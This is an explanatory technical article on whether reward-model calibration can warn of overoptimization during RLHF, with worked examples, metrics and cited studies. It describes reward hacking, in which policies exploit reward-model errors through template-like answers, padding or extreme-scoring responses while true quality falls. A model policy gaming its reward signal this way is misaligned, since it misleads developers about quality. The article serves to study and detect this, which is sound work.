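# Reward model calibration as an early warning of overoptimization

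## What are reward models, overoptimization and calibration?

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses so that it can stand in for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to rate every response a language model writes during training. They then train the language model, which the literature calls the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

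The score only approximates quality. If training optimizes for it hard enough, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving and then get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. A developer who watches only the score will miss this, so it would help to have another measure that changes before the responses get worse. One candidate is calibration, which is how closely a reward model's predicted probabilities match how often people actually prefer one response to another.

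### Learning from pairs

Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time and outputs a single number, the reward. It is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the language model's final internal state into that number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

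The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects rewards to choices. It sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% probability that A is preferred, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2 in the right direction and 2.13 for the same margin in the wrong direction, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression yields probabilities, so every reward model of this kind makes probability forecasts.

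Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the margins, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore doesn't determine this constant, which can be different for each prompt. As a result, a reward of 3.1 on one prompt can't be compared with a reward of 1.4 on another, and a single reward can't be interpreted as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point to warn against using raw rewards as confidence levels. A rise in the average reward over a fixed set of prompts is still meaningful, because the same constants appear before and after. The calibration of a Bradley-Terry reward model is therefore a property of its margins on pairs of responses.

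According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference in rewards matters, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. Real annotators often violate these assumptions. If half of them want brevity and half want detail, no single number per response describes all their preferences, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

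### Two ways to optimize, and the KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights do not change. Because the responses all answer the same prompt, the undetermined constant does not affect which one is kept.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over and over. Left alone, this can carry the policy into repeated text, stray special characters or a switch of language. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximizes

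r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging each response's log probability under that policy minus its log probability under the starting policy. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty on this distance. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

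Overoptimization resembles overfitting but is a different failure. In overfitting, as Lambert explains, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning reward on both old and new prompts, but the reward is not quite the right target.

### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring this requires a trusted record of quality at many points in a run, and collecting that many human labels costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human labelers. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality, called the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million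 to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. They used the gold model to score the results, but not to optimize the policies.

Gold reward first rose and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gold reward R:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd);
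- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β governs how quickly the gain runs out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form probably does not hold at the origin, where it implies an infinite slope, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure.

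Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Policy size hardly affected where the peak fell. In this setup, the KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as ending the run early would have.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the role of data more precisely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold gain a proxy could deliver grew slowly, with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this square root by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow in line with log M, because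 optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to distribution shift, in which the policy moves to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy simply equaled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, gold reward would not fall or even level off. Optimization would select partly for lucky noise, so gold reward would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy.

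The proxies' probabilities were miscalibrated because the labels always favored the response with the higher gold reward, however small the difference. After the experiments, the team corrected this by rescaling each proxy's rewards to fit softer labels. The correction changed no best-of-n choice, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores highest. A reward model can therefore become better calibrated while remaining just as exploitable.

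### The same curve in a 2026 training run

The pattern also appears with rewards other than Bradley-Terry models, and in work after 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical questions. A language model acting as judge checked each response against a written list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 steps, two judges graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. One was the judge that supplied the training reward. The other, a stronger model from a different company that cost 20 times as much, supplied the gold score.

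Both scores rose at first. Near step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Two judges can differ because one is stricter, so Yang and colleagues don't draw conclusions from the size of the gap. Their evidence is that one curve falls while the other rises, which a fixed bias in either judge could not cause because it would only shift a whole curve up or down. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern, so they checked individual criteria. They found template-like answers, full of headers and lists with little content, that the weaker judge accepted and the stronger one did not.

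### Calibration and how to measure it

A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, E[Y | q] = q, where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the annotator picks that response and 0 otherwise. The average is taken over a particular population of pairs, which *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) includes in its definition. The choice of population matters for overoptimization because calibration is usually tested on a fixed set of pairs. For example, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. A good result on such a set does not guarantee calibration on responses from a policy that has been optimized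 against the reward model for hundreds of steps.

A reliability diagram shows how well a reward model is calibrated. It groups the pairs into bins by stated probability and plots how often people agreed in each bin. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. If the preferred response always comes second in the pair, the label is always the same, and a naive diagram would show 100% agreement in every bin. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) has data in this form, and its diagrams cover only half of the probability range. A common remedy is to use the probability of whichever response the reward model favors, which runs from 50% to 100%.

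Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins, weighted by bin size. The following example uses 100 invented preference pairs in three bins.

| Stated probability | Pairs | Average stated | Annotators agreed | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 29 (58%) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
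| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 15 (75%) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.08. Half of it comes from the 20 pairs with the largest margins. Optimization favors responses that the reward model rates far above ordinary ones, so a modest ECE on ordinary pairs can hide serious miscalibration at large margins. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

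A known weakness of ECE is that uninformative forecasts can score perfectly. The reward model in the example picks the right response in 65 of 100 pairs. Stating 65% for every pair would give an ECE of zero but wouldn't distinguish close calls from clear ones. The Brier score, the mean of (q − Y)², rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones, and lower is better. If every pair's forecast equals its bin's average, the overconfident model scores 0.234 and the constant 65% forecast scores 0.228. The same model with its three probabilities corrected to 58%, 70% and 75% scores 0.222, which is better than both.

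### Two reasons for a 50% forecast

A stated probability near 50% can mean that people disagree about which response is better, or that the reward model has learned too little about responses of this kind. More training data reduces the second problem, called epistemic uncertainty, but doesn't remove disagreement among annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to preserve this disagreement, and requires its reward models to reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each response.

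Aouad and colleagues had both kinds in one experiment. When they drew labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the gold reward. Even a proxy that matched the gold reward exactly would have disagreed with those labels, and if it were calibrated, its confidence would have averaged about 66%. This part is simulated disagreement. Adding comparisons improved their results by reducing the other part.

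Overoptimization mostly involves epistemic uncertainty, because the policy moves toward responses for which the reward model has no data. A single margin does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Nothing in the training loss forces the margin toward zero on unfamiliar text either, so a reward model can assign a 95% probability to a preference between responses unlike any in its training data. Researchers usually try to isolate the epistemic part with ensembles, in which several reward models score the same response and the spread of their scores serves as the estimate.

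### Three meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has at least three meanings in this literature, so papers with similar titles can be about different things. The meaning relevant to early warning is the one just defined, that the reward model's preference probabilities match observed frequencies.

Other researchers call a reward model calibrated once they have removed a bias from it, such as a preference for long answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave the same answer a higher reward when it came with a high confidence score, even if the answer was bad. They trained their "calibrated" reward model not to do this. That may well make it a better reward model, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies.

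The third use concerns the policy's confidence in its answers, not the reward model's probabilities. Leng and colleagues report that, with their reward model, a trained Llama3-8B had an ECE 6.44 points lower on grade-school math problems, meaning that its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change small enough to be chance (p = 0.38).

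### What an early warning must do

An early warning has to come before the gold reward peaks. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the peak came at about step 240, so a developer checking every 20 steps would have about a dozen readings to decide on. An alarm at step 400 could still prompt the developer to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but only after overoptimization had begun.

An alarm must also not go off in healthy runs, where gold reward is still rising. This is the harder requirement because proxy reward and KL divergence tend to climb through training whether the policy is getting better or worse. Both will therefore correlate with the decline in any run that ends badly, but a usable alarm needs a threshold that is set in advance and also works for the next run. The fits by Gao and colleagues show why this is difficult for KL. The KL distance at which gold reward peaks depends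 on β, which changes with the size of the reward model, so a cutoff learned with one reward model will be wrong for one of a different size.

Calibration offers two signals that people often confuse. The first is the reward model's own uncertainty, indicated by small margins or the spread of an ensemble. It is available at every step without new labels, but it may be wrong in the same places as the reward. The second is calibration error measured on-policy, on responses from the current policy. This compares the reward model with an outside judgment, which requires labeling fresh pairs. If those pairs compare the current policy with its starting point, the same labels also show directly whether the responses are still improving. In that case, measuring calibration is useful only if it warns of overoptimization sooner, or with fewer labels, than counting wins.

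## What could a calibrated reward model reveal about overoptimization?

If a reward model were calibrated on the policy's current responses, its scores would match their quality on average, so the scores could not keep rising while quality fell. Worsening calibration could therefore be a sign of overoptimization. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring reward-model calibration during training, along with KL divergence, accuracy on held-out preferences and examples with extreme rewards. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), suggests adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, often using ensembles. Whether either approach helps depends on which responses the reward model is calibrated on.

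### When the highest score can be trusted

Under one condition, best-of-n cannot overoptimize at all. The condition needs a score on the same scale as quality, which a raw Bradley-Terry reward is not. One can get such a score by fixing a reference response for each prompt, for example one that the starting policy wrote. The score of a response y is then the predicted probability that people prefer it to the reference,

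q(y) = σ(r(y) − r(reference)),

and its true quality v(y) is the share of people who actually prefer it. The reference's reward is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest reward also has the highest q.

A reward model is calibrated for each prompt if candidates with a score of q have an average true quality of q, or E[v | q, prompt] = q, where v is true quality. Suppose the policy generates n independent candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

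1. Given the n scores, the scores alone settle which candidate wins (a coin flip breaks any tie).
2. Because the candidates are independent, the other scores carry no information about the winner's quality. Only its own score does.
3. By the condition, the winner's expected quality equals its score.
4. Averaging over all possible sets of scores gives E[v(winner)] = E[highest q].

So the score doesn't overstate the winner's quality, however large n is. Expected quality also can't fall as n grows, because an extra candidate can only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged.

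The reward model has to be calibrated on each prompt separately. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a true quality of 0.7 for every response, and half are hard, with a true quality of 0.3 for every response. The reward model gives a score of 0.6 to three quarters of the responses on easy prompts and one quarter of those on hard prompts, and 0.4 to all the others. It is perfectly calibrated over all prompts together, since responses that score 0.6 have an average quality of 0.6 and those that score 0.4 have an average quality of 0.4. But best-of-16 finds a response that scores 0.6 on nearly every prompt, including 99% of the hard ones. The selected responses then have an average score of about 0.6, but their average quality is still 0.5.

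The result extends to an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives each response its starting probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Responses to the same prompt with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so the average quality at each reward doesn't change. A reward model that was calibrated for each prompt on the starting policy would therefore still be calibrated on this one. Real training doesn't reweight responses by reward alone, so the guarantee no longer holds. Among responses with equally high rewards, some may be easier for the policy to learn, such as those that follow a template, and their average quality may be lower.

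### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about their paper, illustrates this with options that are all worth zero and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 on average when there are three options, and by about 2 when there are 30.

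This is consistent with the result for best-of-n, because "unbiased" and "calibrated" are different properties. Estimates are unbiased if options with a true value of v have an average estimate of v, and calibrated if options with an estimate of q have an average true value of q. Whoever chooses sees only the estimates, so calibration is the property that prevents disappointment. In the example, the estimates are unbiased but badly calibrated, because an option with an estimate of 2 is worth 0.

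Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior distribution over true values. If true values and errors are both normal with mean zero and have equal variances, this halves every estimate. When the errors are equally large for all options, the correction lowers expectations but does not change the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the essay imagined ten boxes of gold coins. The first was accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine were each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels was 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins.

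According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winner's estimate is too high by (1 − h²) · σ · κ, where σ is the spread of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. With n = 3 and h² = 0, this gives the 0.85 from the example. For best-of-1,000, κ is about 3.24, so a reward model whose score variance is half noise would overstate the winner by about 1.6 standard deviations.

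In this setting the curse inflates the score without making quality fall. The winner's true advantage is h² · σ · κ, which keeps growing with n. This agrees with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that independent normal noise does not cause a decline in quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which errors do cause one. It assumes that the score is the sum of true quality, which is bounded, and an independent error. A very high score can then come from an excellent response with a moderate error or an ordinary response with a larger one.

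- With normal errors, the larger error is so much rarer that a very high score almost always means an excellent response. Quality keeps improving with n.
- With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, quality levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, the larger error is hardly rarer than the moderate one. Extreme scores become uninformative, and best-of-n ends up no better than a random pick.

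Normal errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Best-of-n can then fall below random selection.

### How a small calibration error can hide a failure

Suppose a reward model's scores are exact except on 0.1% of the responses to each prompt, which it scores at 0.99 although their true quality is 0.2. These errors add 0.001 × 0.79, or about 0.0008, to the expected calibration error, which is too little to notice. But these responses have the highest scores, so best-of-n picks one whenever the candidates include one. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

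The table shows the consequences if the true quality of all the other responses is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

| n | Chance that a faulty response wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.20 |

True quality peaks at about 0.85 near n = 35. At n = 1,000, the winner is hardly better than a random response, although its average score is 0.96.

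Other summaries of calibration don't reliably catch this. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin and matters most in high-risk applications. It would be 0.79 here if the faulty responses had a bin to themselves. With ten bins of equal size, the faulty responses would make up 1% of the top bin, and the gap there would be only 0.008. A test set of 1,000 random responses would also have a 37% chance of containing no faulty ones.

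The underlying problem is that ECE and best-of-n weight responses differently. Gui and colleagues write the expected quality of the winner as

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at quantile u of the reward model's scores. ECE counts every response equally, while best-of-n gives the very top of the ranking n times the weight it has in a random sample. At n = 64, nearly half of the total weight lies above the 99th percentile. A fault in the top 0.1% therefore matters little until n approaches 1,000.

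To see how common such faults are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With Starling-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the loss reached 16.5 points. These failures were rare, but 32 responses per prompt are far too few to reveal a fault in the top 0.1%.

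Similar failures occur outside language models. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the standard method of using a predictive model to estimate the benefit of decisions optimized against such a model. In one of their constructions, the outcome rises linearly with the size of a treatment until just before the maximum treatment, then drops to zero. If the drop covers the last 0.1% of the range, a straight line fits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0003 on a scale where the best outcome is 1. The line peaks at the full treatment, where it predicts nearly 1 but the true outcome is 0. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one, and the standard method still predicted employment gains of around 60%.

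The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* distinguishes these two kinds of error. A learner that has often seen its estimates come out too high can correct them, so calibration largely deals with disappointment caused by ordinary noise. It protects much less against errors at extreme values that the learner has rarely met, and strong optimization pushes a policy toward those values.

### Calibration is not discrimination

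A reward model could also satisfy the condition for safe selection by scoring every response to a prompt at the average quality of responses to that prompt. All candidates would tie, so best-of-n would pick one at random, and the score would match the expected quality of that pick. Like the constant 65% forecast for the invented pairs, this reward model has an ECE of zero but gives no warning about any response, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

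One can separate the two properties by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + irreducible uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the overall frequency, and it is higher when forecasts separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Irreducible uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall frequency, and it does not depend on the forecasts.

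For the 100 invented preference pairs, irreducible uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, reliability is 0.0112 and resolution is 0.0052. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the Brier score of about 0.234. Correcting the three stated probabilities removes only the reliability term, while a constant forecast of 65% removes the resolution as well. Resolution is small here because even the most confident bin does little better than average.

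*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more informative predictions are harder to calibrate. Sampling noise makes this worse. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always predicts the base rate can get a lower measured ECE than one who reports the true probability of every event. For example, if the true probabilities are all around 75%, ten bins of ten pairs each will show gaps of about 11 percentage points by chance alone, while a single bin of all 100 pairs will show a gap of about 3.5. A drop in measured ECE during training could therefore mean only that the reward model has started to give all responses similar scores, so a developer should track resolution as well.

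For best-of-n, discrimination matters more than calibration because the choice depends only on the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever probabilities it assigns, but that in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. Accuracy over all pairs also doesn't measure confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can be right equally often and still support very different decisions if one of them is most confident about its mistakes.

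### Why confidence can rise as quality falls

A reward model's pairwise confidence can rise as the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Early in training, the policy's responses resemble the reference responses, so the average reward margin between them is near 0 and the predicted probability of a win, q, is near 50%. Training then raises the policy's rewards while the reference's reward stays the same. At a margin of 4, q is 98%, and at 6 it is 99.8%. The variance q(1 − q), a common measure of uncertainty, therefore drops from 0.25 to about 0.002.

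For a fixed reference, the reward model's confidence that a response is better is the proxy reward on a different scale. It rises with the proxy reward whether the responses are improving or exploiting the reward model's errors, so it can't distinguish a healthy run from a bad one any better than the reward curve can. An alarm that goes off when confidence is low would become less likely to go off as exploitation proceeds.

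Comparing two responses from the current policy does not solve the problem, because their margin depends on how much they differ. If the policy converges on a single template, the margins shrink and the probabilities return toward 50%, even if the reward model gives the template a very high reward.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows that a reward model's confidence in a policy's summaries can stop matching their quality. The researchers trained a series of summarization policies with different KL penalties, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

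The flattening of the sigmoid is useful in training because it limits how much the policy gains from pushing rewards higher. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested sigmoid-like functions of the reward, centered on a reference, as the training signal. These functions are steepest at the start of training, when the centered rewards are near zero, and flatten as the rewards grow. The centered versions led to higher win rates than the uncentered ones. The same flattening is a drawback for monitoring because a probability already near 1 barely changes with further exploitation.

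### Reported uncertainty and measured calibration error

Reported uncertainty, such as the average of q(1 − q) or the disagreement within an ensemble, depends only on the reward model and the responses. If two groups of people with different tastes read the same responses, the reward model's scores, margins and ensemble spread are the same for both groups, even if one likes the responses and the other doesn't. Reported uncertainty can therefore warn of overoptimization only if training made it higher for responses that the reward model is likely to score wrongly.

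Gui and colleagues tested how well signals with and without labels predicted when a lower n would improve accuracy on held-out prompts, using their 65 combinations. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of the spread of the highest scores, which uses no labels, scored 0.355. The labeled comparison of top-scoring responses with the average scored 0.983. Plain ranking accuracy, which also needs labels, scored 0.972, so looking only at the top had no clear advantage. Only 9 of the 130 test cases were positive, so all of these figures are uncertain.

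The simplest measure of on-policy calibration error is the average predicted probability of beating the reference minus the observed win rate on fresh labeled pairs. Its sign shows whether the reward model overestimates or underestimates the policy, which ECE does not. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured calibration on all 25,600 responses in each training run, using an answer key for the labels. One judge had an ECE of 0.141 and another had 0.074. The higher ECE came mostly from giving correct answers too little credit, not from overoptimization. The better-calibrated judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat throughout training. An alarm based on ECE alone might have stopped the first run unnecessarily.

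True quality equals the score minus the gap, so it peaks when the gap starts to grow as fast as the score. A constant gap is harmless, so a positive gap alone doesn't show that quality has peaked, and no particular size of gap marks the turning point. In the example with the faulty 0.1%, quality peaks near n = 35, when the gap is only 2.7 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small would take hundreds of fresh labels. An alarm set at 5 points would go off near n = 65, when quality is less than one point below its peak and most of the damage is still avoidable.

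## Do label smoothing and mixup make a reward model's confidence more reliable?

Reward models often become overconfident because of the labels they learn from. Each comparison records a single winner, even if many annotators would have picked the other response. With these hard labels, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two responses' scores grows, so training keeps widening the margin long after the model ranks the pair correctly. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that after about 10,000 training steps, nearly all of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. The crowd workers who labeled the data agreed with the researchers who hired them only about 63% of the time, so probabilities this extreme can't be calibrated.

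Label smoothing and mixup replace hard labels with softer ones during training. Most evidence of how they affect calibration comes from image classifiers.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves a small share ε of each label to the other outcome. A response that won its comparison counts as having won with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. For a pair with margin m = r(chosen) − r(rejected), the loss becomes

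−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

Because log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m, this equals −log σ(m) + ε · m, so smoothing adds a penalty of ε per unit of margin. The smoothed loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and corresponds to a probability of 90%. If the margin is already 4, training on the ordinary loss still widens it slightly (the slope is −0.018), while training on the smoothed loss narrows it (the slope is +0.082).

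Most preferences are not unanimous. If people prefer A to B with probability p, the average smoothed label for A is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and the stated probability that minimizes the expected loss is

q = p + ε(1 − 2p).

The table works this out for ε = 0.1.

| True preference p | Best stated probability q | Margin for p | Margin for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
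| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 90% | unlimited | 2.20 |

Every probability moves one fifth of the way toward 50%. A reward model that reached this optimum would be underconfident, by 4 percentage points at a true preference of 70% and by 10 points at certainty. Smoothing can therefore improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence that training would otherwise produce, and the right ε depends on how large that overconfidence is.

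The formula has no term for how familiar a response is. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, the best stated probability is 66% whether the training data hold thousands of similar pairs or only a handful. For an early warning, confidence must drop as the policy moves away from the data, but this rule lowers it by the same amount at any distance. The rule can also be undone with p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so the smoothed probability contains the same information as the original. Like the rescaling that Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied to their proxies, the rule leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

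A Bradley-Terry reward model can't match the smoothed targets on every pair at once. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 2.2 and B beats C by the same margin, so A beats C by 4.4. The true preferences are 90%, 90% and 98.8%, and smoothing turns them into targets of 82%, 82% and 89%. Those targets correspond to margins of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1, but A's margin over C has to equal the sum of the other two. If the three comparisons are equally common, the model fits best by predicting 78%, 78% and 93%. It still ranks the three responses correctly, but how much confidence it loses on a pair depends on which other comparisons are in the data.

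### Mixup

Mixup trains a model on blends of its training examples. It takes two examples with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the label y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Mixup gives a blend of 70% of a cat photo and 30% of a dog photo the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The blending weight, 0.7 in this example, is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 1/2. With a small α, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so the blends resemble real examples. With α = 1, all weights are equally likely, and with a large α, most are close to 1/2.

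Two sentences can't be averaged the way the pixels of two photos can. When Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) applied mixup to text classifiers in *On Mixup Training*, they instead mixed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words.

Preference pairs need a further adjustment. If the preferred response always comes first, every label is 1, and a blend of two pairs also has a label of 1, so nothing gets softer. One solution is to mix each pair with its own reversed copy. Let h(A) and h(B) be the reward model's final internal states for the two responses, and suppose annotators preferred A. The pair (A, B) has the label 1 and the pair (B, A) has the label 0. Their blend is

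- first response: λh(A) + (1 − λ)h(B);
- second response: λh(B) + (1 − λ)h(A);
- label: λ.

The last layer of a reward model is linear, so if the original pair has margin m, the blended pair has margin (2λ − 1)m. At λ = 0.9, the label is 90% and the blended margin is 0.8m, so the loss is lowest when 0.8m = 2.2, or m = 2.7. With α = 1, the loss averaged over all weights is lowest at a margin of about 2.6 when the preference is certain, which is a probability of 93%. A true preference of 70% stays at almost 70%. Mixup of this kind therefore works much like label smoothing, in that it limits the margin on clear preferences, and the limit doesn't depend on how familiar the responses are.

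Mixing at the word embeddings, or across pairs with different prompts, would give the network new inputs to process, but it would also carry more risk of wrong labels. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) prove that a lower bound on the chance of a wrong label rises with the distance between the classes being mixed, since a point halfway between two classes may belong to a third or to none. Image classifiers they trained only on blends of similar images were better calibrated than those trained only on blends of dissimilar images. The same problem could arise with text, where a blend of a short correct answer and a long incorrect one may resemble a third kind of answer whose quality is not the average of the two.

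### Beyond the training examples

Mixup blends pairs of training examples, and each blend lies on the straight line between its two examples. Mixup therefore constrains a reward model only inside the convex hull of its data, the smallest region that contains all the examples and the lines between them. A policy can move outside that region as it is optimized against the reward model.

Suppose that, in every training pair, the preferred response has exactly one more supporting detail than the other, and that the reward rises in proportion to the number of details. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 limits the reward for one detail to 2.2, and the mixup scheme above limits it to 2.6. The policy then learns to write responses with five more details than the reference. Their reward exceeds the reference's by 11 or 13, so the predicted probability of a win is above 99.99%, even if annotators find the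 responses padded. Hard labels would have made the reward even steeper, so softer labels reduce the overconfidence, but the reward model still becomes more confident as the policy adds details.

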